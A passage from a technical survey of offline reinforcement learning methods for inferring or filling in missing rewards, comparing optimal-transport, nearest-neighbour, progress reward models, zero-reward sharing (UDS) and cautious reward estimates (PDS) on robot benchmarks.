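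With these labels, the method had the highest average return on 36 of 41 simulated manipulation tasks. On a task of pulling an object with a stick, it reached 4,128, while the best alternative, behavioral cloning on all the data, reached 592. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the full ground-truth rewards, so it's unclear how much using inferred rewards lowers the return.

A graph of a million nodes has about a trillion weights, too many to compute at once, so Qu and colleagues cut each dataset into slices. Even a slice of 40,000 pairs took nearly 20 gigabytes of memory. Labels can't spread between slices, so each slice needs its own labels.

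The results also depend heavily on how the method measures distance. Treating the state as one undivided part and the action as another cut the return on a hammering task from 4,532 to 1,034. On all four manipulation tasks in this test, the undivided version scored below cloning all the data, which uses no rewards, even though the method had at least 100,000 correct labels.

### Matching an episode to a demonstration

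Even without reward labels, a team can measure how closely an unlabelled episode resembles a demonstration. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) does this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material with the least total effort. Each timestep of the unlabelled episode is like a pile containing an equal share of sand, and each timestep of the demonstration is like a hole that needs an equal share. Moving sand from a pile to a hole takes more effort when their two states are further apart.

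If the episode has $T$ timesteps and the demonstration has $T'$, the cheapest plan $\mu^*$ solves

$$\min_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T'} c(s_t, s^e_{t'})\,\mu_{t,t'} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'} = \frac{1}{T}, \quad \sum_t \mu_{t,t'} = \frac{1}{T'}.$$

Here $c$ is the distance between two states and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the amount of sand moved between them. The reward of a timestep is the negative of what its sand cost to move:

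$$\hat r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'} c(s_t, s^e_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

The robot can't get full reward by copying only the easy beginning of a demonstration. Suppose a demonstration passes through positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. An episode through the same positions matches it exactly, so its rewards are all 0, the highest possible value. An episode that stays at position 0 for three timesteps still has to be matched to all three positions, at an average distance of $(0+1+2)/3 = 1$, so its rewards sum to −1.

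However, the plan does not depend on the order in which states are visited. An episode that visits positions 2, 1 and 0 also has zero cost. If the states record positions but not velocities, taking a stack of blocks apart earns the same rewards as building it.

Luo and colleagues pass the rewards through an exponential function to put them in a suitable range, then train a policy with IQL. When they have several demonstrations, they align each episode with each demonstration separately and keep the rewards from the one that gives the highest total. Labelling a million timesteps takes about a minute on a graphics card.

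Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, dispense with the alignment. For each logged transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state, they find the most similar transition in the demonstration. If the distance between the two is $d$ and the action has $|\mathcal{A}|$ dimensions, the reward is

$$\hat r = \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{\beta d}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the scale of the reward and how quickly it falls with distance. The method rewards each transition independently, so it works even when the log contains only fragments of episodes. But it doesn't require an episode to cover the whole demonstration, so a robot that stays near the demonstration's first state could earn a high reward at every timestep. Comparing actions gives some protection against this, because a robot that stays put takes different actions from one that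 is starting to move.

### One demonstration may be enough, at least in simulation

Both groups tested their methods on nine simulated locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline RL benchmark. Scores are scaled so that an expert would get about 100 on each dataset. The table gives total scores over the nine datasets, and every row uses IQL as the offline RL algorithm.

| Source of the rewards | One demonstration | Ten demonstrations |
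|---|---|---|
| ORIL's classifier | 588.5 | 618.3 |
| Optimal transport | 685.5 | 694.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 713.3 | 716.1 |
| Ground-truth reward, no demonstrations | 692.4 | 692.4 |

One demonstration was enough to roughly match the ground-truth reward, and nine more added little. However, the researchers used the hidden reward to choose the best episode in each dataset as the demonstration. In practice, a team would have to find or record an equally good one.

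High scores on the benchmark also don't require accurate rewards, as Shin and colleagues' results with a constant reward suggest. In the same comparison, cloning the 10% of episodes with the highest true returns scored 666.2 without a critic. The high scores therefore show that similarity rewards can be used to train good policies on these datasets, but are weak evidence that the rewards are accurate.

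On six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot navigating mazes, optimal transport scored 384.0 and nearest neighbour 400.8, compared with 378.0 for the ground-truth reward. Both methods also beat the ground-truth reward on eight datasets for a simulated robot hand, where nearest neighbour scored 153.6 and the ground-truth reward 116.4. But nearly all of that lead comes from two datasets in which the hand manipulates a pen. On the other six, no method scored above 6, including IQL with the ground-truth reward.

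Nearest-neighbour rewards were also sensitive to the search procedure. When Lyu and colleagues replaced their search with HNSW, which finds approximate neighbours by moving through a graph, the total locomotion score fell from 713.3 to 386.4, below the 466.7 achieved by behaviour cloning on the full dataset. They kept all other settings fixed, so retuning might have recovered some of the loss.

These experiments used compact descriptions of the state, such as joint angles and speeds, and Lyu and colleagues leave camera images to future work. Pixel distances between images would be a poor guide to reward, because a moving shadow can change more pixels than a gripper letting go of a block, so a method for real video has to learn which differences matter for reward.

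### Learning progress from many tasks

A reward model can learn from recordings of many tasks, each with a written instruction. Given a video and an instruction, it predicts how far the robot has got through the task. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) trains such a model without human progress labels. The target is $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a successful episode with $T$ frames, and 0 for every frame of a video that doesn't match the instruction.

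Successful episodes contain no failures, so Zhang and colleagues make some by playing parts of videos backwards. From a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, they might keep the first 60 frames and then replay the last 20 of those in reverse. The targets rise to 0.60 and then fall back to 0.40. If the robot had just grasped the cup, the reversed frames look like the robot dropping it.

The training data consisted of about 5 demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings. The reward model then labelled the demonstrations with rewards, and IQL trained a first policy on them, with a bonus at the end of each demonstration. For each new task, the robot practised online using the model's rewards. No one had to demonstrate the new task, but a person had to reset the scene and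 signal when the robot succeeded.

On eight new simulated tasks, the average success rate reached 79% after 100,000 steps of practice, about twice that of the best alternative reward model. On a real two-armed robot, the policy trained only on labelled recordings averaged only 12% over five tasks, and an hour of practice raised this to 68%. Most of the evidence for this reward model comes from online RL.

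Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The correlation with the correct order was 0.82. It fell to 0.56 without reversed videos, and to 0.18 when the training data included no demonstrations from the robot's own setting. This last version still followed progress through successful videos of new tasks almost as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77 instead of 0.79, so a model can learn to do this without learning to recognise failure.

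### Using the scores to select logged behaviour

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a reward model can help a policy learn from recordings alone. They trained their reward model on subtask boundaries that people had marked in about 700 recordings of T-shirt folding, and created examples of failure by reversing parts of videos, as Zhang and colleagues did. They then used the model to decide which parts of 200 hours of recordings a policy should copy.

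The weight of each short sequence of actions depends on how much predicted progress changes from its start to its end. A large gain gets full weight, a small gain gets partial weight, and a loss gets none. This is a form of weighted cloning without a critic. The researchers tested each policy 12 times from a flattened shirt and 12 times from a crumpled one.

| Policy training | Flattened shirt | Crumpled shirt |
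|---|---|---|
| Cloning all 200 hours | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Cloning only episodes under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighting by a ReWiND reward model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighting by Chen and colleagues' reward model | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The ReWiND model in this comparison learned from the same folding recordings but used elapsed time to measure progress. On attempts by a real robot, it correctly classified 7 of 12 failures, while the model trained on subtask boundaries classified all 12. Time order needs no annotation, but here it produced a much less useful reward. The sample is small, though the difference on crumpled shirts is five successes.

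Reusing old recordings is much less useful if people must mark subtask boundaries again for each new task. A successor, *SARM2* (2026), tries to avoid this by assigning each moment to one of 22 basic actions that many tasks share. *Large Reward Models* (2026) applies a general reward model to 60 recorded attempts at each of four real-robot tasks. The method repeats the best attempts in the training data, cuts promising ones off soon after their progress score peaks, and discards the rest. Its reward model improved the policies more consistently than Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model for images and text, although Qwen3-VL gave the best result on one task.

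A model can also learn from real failures without being told how much progress each one made. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns progress from time order in demonstrations, and it learns from pairs of videos to prefer a demonstration to a failed attempt at the same task. This requires knowing which attempts failed, and logged episodes often lack that information.

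Liang and colleagues tested the model in online RL, offline RL with a mix of good and poor episodes, data selection for imitation, and failure detection. They report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each category of policy-learning experiment.

### When a failure looks like success

In the three-node example, the block held just above its target received a reward of 0.73, although its ground-truth reward is 0, because the held block looks like the finished stack. Nearest-neighbour rewards have the same problem. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a six-dimensional action, a transition at a distance of 0.5 from the demonstration receives a reward of $\exp(-0.5 \times 0.5/6) = 0.96$.

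How much this matters depends on the task. A simulated robot that runs slightly more slowly than the demonstrator usually deserves slightly less reward, so similarity is a reasonable guide. In stacking, similar states can deserve very different rewards, because a centimetre can separate complete success from failure.

On a real robot, a policy trained with a poor reward model can barely improve. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared different sources of reward by using online RL to train a robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel. With scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, the policy's success rate rose only from 5% to 10% over 20 trials. Rewards from a person raised it to 75%.

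To train a better reward model, Lee and colleagues turned successful recordings into examples of failures and near misses. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. Another method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the robot finishes. The final training set had about 45,000 examples with scores from 1 to 5. People scored some of the real attempts, and a model checked the synthetic examples. People checked every example in the test set.

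The resulting model raised success to 50% on the monkey task. On a drawer-opening task, success rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% using human rewards and 45% using Gemini's. These policies also learned online, so the results don't measure how well the rewards would work with a fixed dataset.

The effect of the synthetic failures is harder to judge. For a smaller version of the model, removing them raised the average error on the full test set from 0.85 to 1.45 points. But on 1,000 real attempts with human scores, the error was 0.81 with the synthetic failures and 0.80 without them. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute the overall gain to wider coverage of tasks and robots. However, much of the rest of the test set came from the same procedure as the synthetic training examples, so the gain may partly reflect the similarity between training and test examples.

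Other studies describe the errors that reward models make. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that they often give moderate progress scores when objects are close together or aligned but the task isn't complete. They also miss brief events and misjudge objects that are partly out of view. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general-purpose model gave rewards on a nut-assembly task before the robot had finished. A policy trained on those rewards learned to collect them without ever completing the task.

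Even reward models trained for robotics can reinforce the wrong behaviour along with the right one. *CriticHack* (2026) tested this on a simulated drawer task, starting from a policy that succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five training runs with Robometer's rewards and in all three with the larger RoboReward model. Training on the ground-truth reward raised success at least as much as Robometer did and left wrong-object failures unchanged. Opening the wrong drawer involves nearly all the right motions, which may be why a model trained to recognise progress rewards it.

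In these online experiments, a policy can search for behaviour that the reward model overrates. An offline policy can't, but its dataset may already contain many near misses, which half-trained policies and inexperienced operators often produce. If the reward model scores those episodes as successes, pessimism offers little protection, because the dataset covers their actions well.

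## Zero, predicted and cautious rewards for unlabelled data

When part of the log already has true rewards, a designer can give the unlabelled data the lowest possible reward, which avoids rewarding near misses. The designer can also use the predictions of a model trained on the labelled part, or deliberately lower those predictions where labels are scarce. The best-known papers on these methods reach sharply conflicting conclusions, sometimes on the same benchmark.

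### Giving unlabelled transitions the lowest reward

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest way to fill in missing rewards, which it calls unlabelled data sharing (UDS). UDS keeps the true rewards where they exist, gives every other transition the lowest reward the task allows, and runs offline RL on all the data. Yu, Kumar and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the lowest is 0. If a task gives a reward of −1 for every step until success, unlabelled transitions must also get −1 before rescaling, because a 0 would mark them all as successes.

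Extra transitions improve the critic's picture of where each action leads, which reduces sampling error. But their false zeros add reward bias. Yu and colleagues analyse a learner that maximises estimated return minus a penalty for leaving the data, and prove that with high probability

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_\beta) - B - E + I.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of the learned policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the average behaviour in the combined data, and $I$ is the improvement that the learner finds within that data. The reward bias is

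$$B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left(d^{\beta}(s,a) - d^{\pi}(s,a)\right)\left(1-f(s,a)\right) r(s,a),$$

where $d^\beta$ and $d^\pi$ measure how often the recorded behaviour and the learned policy visit a state-action pair, and $f$ is the labelled fraction of the transitions at that pair. The sampling error is of order

$$E \sim \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{D(s)}{n(s)}},$$

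where $n(s)$ is the number of transitions logged at a state and $D(s)$ measures how far the policy departs from the recorded actions there.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the task. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, so the bias is multiplied by 100 and the sampling error by nearly 10,000. In long tasks, a large amount of wrongly labelled data can therefore be useful. The guarantee is also relative to $\pi_\beta$, so adding good episodes raises the starting point even if all their rewards are wrong.

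### When the ranking of actions survives

With zeros filled in, the average reward at each state-action pair is $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If one tenth of the transitions at every pair have labels, a reward of 1 becomes 0.1 and all returns shrink by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. In the bound, $B$ becomes the return of the recorded behaviour minus that of the learned policy, all multiplied by 0.9, which is negative whenever the learned policy improves on the recorded behaviour. The designer may still have to adjust the learner, because a fixed penalty for leaving the data is now ten times as large relative to the rewards.

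Random labelling covers an equal fraction of each action's transitions only on average. Suppose the log contains 10,000 transitions for each of two actions, worth 0.55 and 0.50, and people label a random 1%. Each action gets about 100 labels, give or take 10. This 10% variation is about as large as the relative difference in reward, so if unlabelled transitions are given zero reward, the worse action ends up with the higher average about one time in four.

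Systematically uneven labelling does more harm. Suppose action A has 10 labelled transitions with a reward of 1 and 90 unlabelled ones, while action B has 10 labelled transitions with a reward of 0.5 and no unlabelled ones. Counting unlabelled transitions as zero gives A an average reward of 0.1 and B an average of 0.5, so the learner prefers B, although A is twice as good.

Yu and colleagues reduce this effect by drawing half of each training batch from the labelled data and half from the unlabelled data. In the example, a quarter of the batch would then be labelled data for A, a quarter labelled data for B, and half unlabelled data for A. A's average rises to 0.33, which is still too low.

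### How well zero rewards work

Yu and colleagues tested UDS with CQL on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones, which they created by hiding the simulator's rewards. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy. An expert scores about 100.

| Labelled / unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero reward | Zero reward, reweighted | True rewards throughout |
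|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert / random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert / medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert / expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium / random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium / expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random / medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random / expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabelled data with zero rewards was worse than discarding it in two rows of the table. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the false zeros were the likely cause, since using true rewards for the same transitions raised the score from 9.9 to 38.9. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, true rewards did no better than zeros, so the added behaviour itself caused the drop.

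Zero rewards are least accurate when the unlabelled data comes from experts, yet UDS scored close to the score obtained with true rewards in all three of those rows. A pessimistic learner stays near the recorded behaviour, and nearly all of that behaviour was expert.

AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, was easier for UDS because most of the zero rewards were correct. The million unlabelled transitions came from trips to other places, and the labelled data came from ten expert demonstrations. UDS scored 82.7 in a medium-sized maze, compared with 17.2 for the labelled data alone, and 33.1 compared with 0.7 in a large one. It also worked from camera images. Over ten simulated tasks of lifting and placing objects, the average success rate was 67% with zero rewards, 66% with true rewards and 61% with only the labelled data.

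The most surprising result comes from four simulated Meta-World tasks, in which a robot opens or closes a door or a drawer. Each task borrows the other tasks' recordings. About 60% of the borrowed data succeeded at the task it was borrowed for, so a reward of zero was often wrong. UDS still averaged 56%, close to the 59% for true rewards.

That average covers large differences between tasks. The door and drawer usually start closed in recordings of other tasks, so 99% of the borrowed data counted as success at closing the door. UDS succeeded 12% of the time on that task, compared with 48% with true rewards. On opening the drawer, only 0.1% of the borrowed data counted as success, so nearly all the zeros were correct, and UDS reached 62%. On closing the drawer, UDS reached almost 100% even though most of the zeros were wrong, but so did a policy trained on the labelled data alone.

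Yu and colleagues also filtered the borrowed data to vary its success rate. UDS averaged 21% when 5% of the data was successful, 54% at 50% and 57% at 90%. More successful data meant more wrong zero labels, but the policies improved because the behaviour that produced the data was better, as the bound's dependence on $\pi_\beta$ suggests.

### Reweighting the unlabelled data

Giving less weight to some unlabelled transitions can reduce the bias while keeping every filled-in reward at zero. Yu and colleagues show that the bias is smallest when the training data follows

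$$d(s,a) \propto \sqrt{d_L(s,a)\,d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $d_L$ is the distribution of the labelled data. Training should concentrate on pairs that are common in the labelled data and that the learned policy also visits. Accounting for sampling error as well pulls the weights further towards what the policy visits.

Estimating these visit frequencies offline is difficult, so the practical method, CDS+UDS, borrows an earlier rule called conservative data sharing. Each unlabelled transition gets the weight

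$$w(s,a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - q}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, $q$ is a percentile of the critic's values on the labelled data (the median in the single-task experiments), and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights change. A transition that the critic rates at exactly $q$ gets a weight of 0.5.

In the example of A and B, a weight of $w$ on A's unlabelled transitions gives A an average of $10/(10+90w)$, so A overtakes B only if $w$ is below 1/9. The rule works in the right direction, because the critic initially rates A below the labelled median and so gives its unlabelled transitions less than half weight. Whether the weight falls far enough depends on $\tau$. The rule is also somewhat circular, since a critic trained on biased rewards sets the weights on those same rewards.

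Reweighting improved on plain UDS in six of the seven hopper settings and raised the success rate on closing the door from 12% to 54%. It also helps by setting aside unhelpful behaviour, separately from any effect on false zeros. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, applying the same weights to true rewards, which contain no false zeros, raised the score from 64.6 to 82.5.

### Why a policy exploits predicted rewards

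A reward model trained on the labelled transitions can predict rewards that are too high. Filling in zeros seems less sensible, but it avoids this error when zero is the lowest possible reward.

Suppose a state offers six actions. One has many labels, and the model correctly predicts its reward of 0.6. The other five have few labels and a true reward of 0.4 each, and the model predicts 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. These five predictions are right on average, but the policy chooses the action with the prediction of 0.7 and receives 0.4 instead of 0.6.

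The bias formula shows the same effect. If missing rewards are filled in with $\hat r$, the error term $(1-f)r$ becomes $r - \hat r$. When $\hat r$ is zero, this error is never negative, so pairs that the policy visits more often than the recorded behaviour did can only reduce $B$. When $\hat r$ comes from a reward model, the error is negative wherever the prediction is too high. Training makes the policy visit those pairs more often than the recorded behaviour did, so $d^\beta - d^\pi$ is also negative, and the product is positive and adds to the bias.

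As with near misses, pessimism offers little protection, because an action with 1,000 unlabelled transitions counts as well covered even though its reward is a guess.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, predicting rewards scored 0 in both single-task AntMaze settings. On the hopper, with medium unlabelled data and 10,000 labelled expert transitions, prediction scored 51.7 and assigning zero rewards scored 64.4. With 20,000 labelled transitions, prediction scored 96.7 and zeros scored 99.2, so prediction had done poorly there largely because it had too few labels. When the labelled transitions came from random behaviour instead, doubling their number raised prediction's score only from 33.4 to 47.5, while zeros had scored 51.9 before the doubling.

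### A cautious lower bound

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward model but subtract its uncertainty. Their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), assumes in its theoretical form that known features $\phi(s,a)$ describe each state-action pair and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It estimates the weights $\theta$ by ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls them towards zero:

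$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \left(\phi_i^\top\theta - r_i\right)^2 + \nu\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

(The paper prints $\nu/2$, but the uncertainty formula below corresponds to $\nu$.) The filled-in reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\left\{\phi^\top\hat\theta - \alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\; 0\right\}, \qquad \Lambda = \nu I + \sum_{i \in \text{labelled}}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

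The square root is large when few labelled transitions resemble the pair. The penalty weight $\alpha$ sets how cautious the reward is, and clipping at zero keeps the reward from falling below the minimum.

The formula becomes simple if every state-action pair has its own feature. A pair with $n$ labels and an observed mean reward of $\bar r$ then gets

$$\hat r = \max\left\{\frac{n\bar r}{n+\nu} - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+\nu}},\; 0\right\}.$$

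With $\alpha = 1$, $\nu = 1$ and an observed mean of 0.8, the number of labels changes the reward as follows.

| Labels | Ridge estimate | Uncertainty | Cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 0.768 | 0.200 | 0.568 |
| 99 | 0.792 | 0.100 | 0.692 |

With no labels the method gives the same reward as UDS, and with many labels its reward approaches the ordinary prediction. It also ranks A and B correctly. Each has 10 labels, so A gets $0.909 - 0.302 = 0.607$ and B gets $0.455 - 0.302 = 0.153$, and A's 90 unlabelled transitions have no effect on its reward. However, caution can rank a better action lower when it has few labels. An action with a reward of 0.9 and only two labels gets 0.02, which is below B's reward.

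A penalty weight of 1 is too small for the formal guarantee. For two actions with 20 labels in total and a 5% failure probability, the theorem's value is about 7.7, which would clip both A and B to zero. The practical version therefore chooses its penalty by a rule of thumb. It trains ten neural networks on the labels, takes the lowest of their predictions, and subtracts $k$ times their standard deviation, with

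$$k = 25 \times \frac{\max(\mu_L - \mu_U,\, 0)}{|\mu_L|}.$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\mu_U$ are the mean predicted rewards on the labelled and unlabelled data. If the unlabelled mean is 10% lower than the labelled mean, $k$ is 2.5. If it is higher, $k$ is 0 and the only remaining caution comes from taking the lowest of the ten predictions.

Hu and colleagues paired each way of filling in the missing rewards with IQL and tested it on the hopper and a two-legged walker, using 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled transitions. The settings below have the largest mismatch between labelled and unlabelled data.

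| Robot, labelled / unlabelled data | Zero | Predicted | Cautious | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert / random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper, random / expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker, expert / random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker, random / expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Zero rewards worked better than predicted rewards when the unlabelled behaviour was poor, but predicted rewards worked much better when it was good. The cautious reward was best in three of the four settings. But it also beat the true rewards in all four, so these scores don't measure how accurate the filled-in rewards are.

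Averaging several networks doesn't explain the gain. In a separate comparison with expert labelled data and random unlabelled data, ten networks without a penalty scored 39.4 on the hopper and 18.9 on the walker, while PDS scored 61.5 and 77.6. Those PDS scores are much higher than the 42.7 and 39.5 that the paper reports elsewhere for what appear to be the same datasets, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

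### Unlabelled data teaches dynamics, not rewards

The theory behind PDS separates what each kind of data contributes. If both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the $d$ features, then with high probability the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_L C_L + N_U C_U}} \;+\; \frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_L C_L}}.$$

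$N_L$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions. $C_L$ and $C_U$ measure how well each dataset covers what the best policy would do. The largest possible reward is $r_{\max}$, and $c$ is a constant. The terms $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ grow only logarithmically with the amount of data.

The expression on the left is the dynamics error, the error in learning what actions lead to, and every transition helps to reduce it. The expression on the right is the error in learning rewards, and only labelled transitions reduce it. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled transitions and adds 99,000 unlabelled ones with the same coverage. The dynamics error falls to a tenth and the reward error doesn't change. To halve the reward error, the team must label 3,000 more transitions, or perhaps fewer if it chooses them well. With unlimited unlabelled data, only the rewards remain uncertain.

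Hu and colleagues argue that UDS can't match this guarantee, because the average error of its rewards stays constant if labelled and unlabelled data grow in proportion. They are right about the error, but it doesn't determine which policy is better. If one tenth of the samples of every state-action pair are labelled, UDS gets most rewards badly wrong but still ranks every policy correctly.

Linear dynamics are also a strong assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends PDS to rewards and values that can be any sufficiently smooth function. The method uses a kernel $k$, which measures the similarity of two state-action pairs, and subtracts more from the predicted reward when a pair is less similar to the labelled ones.

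Suppose all 99 labels from the earlier example belong to a single pair. That pair still gets 0.692. With the same penalty weight, another pair gets

$$\hat r = \max\left\{0.792\,k - \sqrt{1 - 0.99\,k^2},\; 0\right\},$$

which is 0.27 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.8. An unlabelled near miss would therefore earn much less than a labelled success. But so would an unlabelled success at the same distance, because the method lowers the reward for lack of evidence, not because it recognises the failure.

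In the resulting bound, the reward error again depends only on labelled data. Lai and colleagues split the data into $H$ parts, one for each step of a task of length $H$. According to their comparison with PDS, this improves the dynamics error by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and worsens it by $\sqrt H$, so it helps only when there are more features ($d$) than steps. These simple rates assume that the data covers every direction in feature space. Lai and colleagues show that this is impossible for kernels with infinitely many dimensions, including the squared exponential kernel used in their experiments. Their general bound still applies to that kernel, but it doesn't guarantee a particular rate of improvement.

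### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers' results conflict most on the hopper with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, where zero reward scored 95.9 in one paper and 4.3 in the other.

| | UDS paper | PDS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RL algorithm | CQL | IQL |
| Labelled random transitions | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Unlabelled expert transitions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Score with zero reward | 95.9 | 4.3 |
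| Score with true rewards | 102.8 | 40.1 |

The amount of expert data probably matters. Yu and colleagues kept CQL and the 10,000 labelled transitions fixed and varied only the number of unlabelled expert transitions. Zero reward scored 97.0 with a million, 81.8 with 100,000 and 10.0 with 10,000, while true rewards scored 71.9 with 10,000. UDS can therefore fail on this task even when the algorithm stays the same. But the PDS experiment also used 100,000 expert transitions, so the amount of expert data alone doesn't explain its score of 4.3, unless the five times larger set of labelled random transitions in that experiment made the difference.

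It could have, for the same reason that A lost to B. In states that the random and expert recordings share, such as the start of an episode, the random actions receive their real rewards while the expert actions receive zero. This can lead the critic to rate the random actions higher, and more of them could strengthen the effect. The algorithm may matter as well, since IQL scored only 40.1 with true rewards.

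On Meta-World, both papers use the same mix of data, with 152,000 labelled transitions for two of the tasks and ten expert demonstrations for each of the others. Yet Yu and colleagues report average success rates of 56% for zeros and 41% for predictions, while Hu and colleagues report average returns of 57 for zeros, 106 for predictions and 119 for PDS. In both papers, prediction is far better for closing the door, where nearly all the zeros are wrong. The results differ most for opening the drawer, where Yu and colleagues report 62% for zeros and 13% for predictions with CQL, while Hu and colleagues report returns of 30 for zeros and 103 for predictions with IQL.

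The AntMaze results suggest that the two papers conflict partly because their reward models differ. When recordings from a medium-sized maze were divided at random among three tasks, zero rewards scored 26.5 in the UDS paper and 19.6 in the PDS paper, a modest difference, but predicted rewards scored 3.8 and 27.2 respectively. For tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, Yu and colleagues (UDS) trained a classifier, while Hu and colleagues (PDS) fitted their predictions by regression.

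The papers agree that zero rewards beat predicted rewards in one important case, on the hopper with expert labelled data and random unlabelled data. Neither paper isolates the cause of the remaining conflict. Doing so would require running both algorithms with both kinds of reward model on the same data.

### Caution about rewards alone

In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a single algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, to compare all the ways of filling in the missing rewards. Unlike CQL and IQL, which they don't use, fitted Q-iteration has no built-in pessimism; it simply trains a critic repeatedly. In a small synthetic task with 32 labelled transitions, UDS got worse as they added unlabelled data, while PDS and their own method generally did best.

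They also simulated deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, using models fitted to one patient's recordings. An implanted device records brain signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every two minutes. This gave 160 labelled observations and 19,200 unlabelled ones. The policy chooses between high and low stimulation, and its total reward is negative, so values closer to zero are better.

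| Filling | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None (labelled data only) | −1198 |
| Lowest reward (UDS) | −1205 |
| Predicted | −1166 |
| Cautious (PDS) | −1142 |
| Cautious (Zhu and colleagues' method) | −1124 |

UDS did slightly worse than ignoring the unlabelled data, even though the labels came at regular intervals and so covered roughly the same situations as the rest of the data. With such coverage, UDS should preserve the ranking of actions. Scarce labels are a plausible explanation. With about one real reward for every 120 filled-in ones, chance differences in where the labels fall can outweigh the true differences between actions. The test also put UDS at a disadvantage, because its guarantee assumes a pessimistic learner.

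PDS uses caution both in its reward estimates and in its offline RL algorithm. Zhu and colleagues keep only the caution about rewards, reasoning that abundant unlabelled data makes caution about dynamics unnecessary. Their theory requires the labelled data to cover what the best policy would do and the combined data to cover what any policy might do, a condition they call semi-coverage. Under this condition, with unlimited unlabelled data, the remaining loss is proportional to the error in the cautious reward.

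Their method also uses unlabelled data to make the reward estimate more precise:

1. Fit a flexible model, a random forest, to the labelled rewards.
2. Fit a simpler linear model to the forest's errors on the labelled data.
3. Fit a second linear model to the forest's predictions on the unlabelled data.
4. Add the two linear models together and subtract a margin for their uncertainty.

This doesn't contradict the lesson of PDS, because all the information about rewards still comes from the labels. The unlabelled states only show how often each situation occurs, which helps summarise the forest's predictions in a linear model. However, the method's two goals conflict, because the gain in precision comes from patterns that the forest finds and the linear model misses, but the estimate is a reliable lower bound only if the linear model misses little.

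Whether dropping caution about dynamics helps also depends on the unlabelled data. When Zhu and colleagues added that caution back, the policy did better if the unlabelled behaviour was close to optimal and worse if it was close to random. Near-optimal data contains few bad actions, so an algorithm without caution has little evidence that those actions are bad. Random data shows what happens after almost any action, so extra caution only holds the policy back.

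## Choosing which timesteps to label

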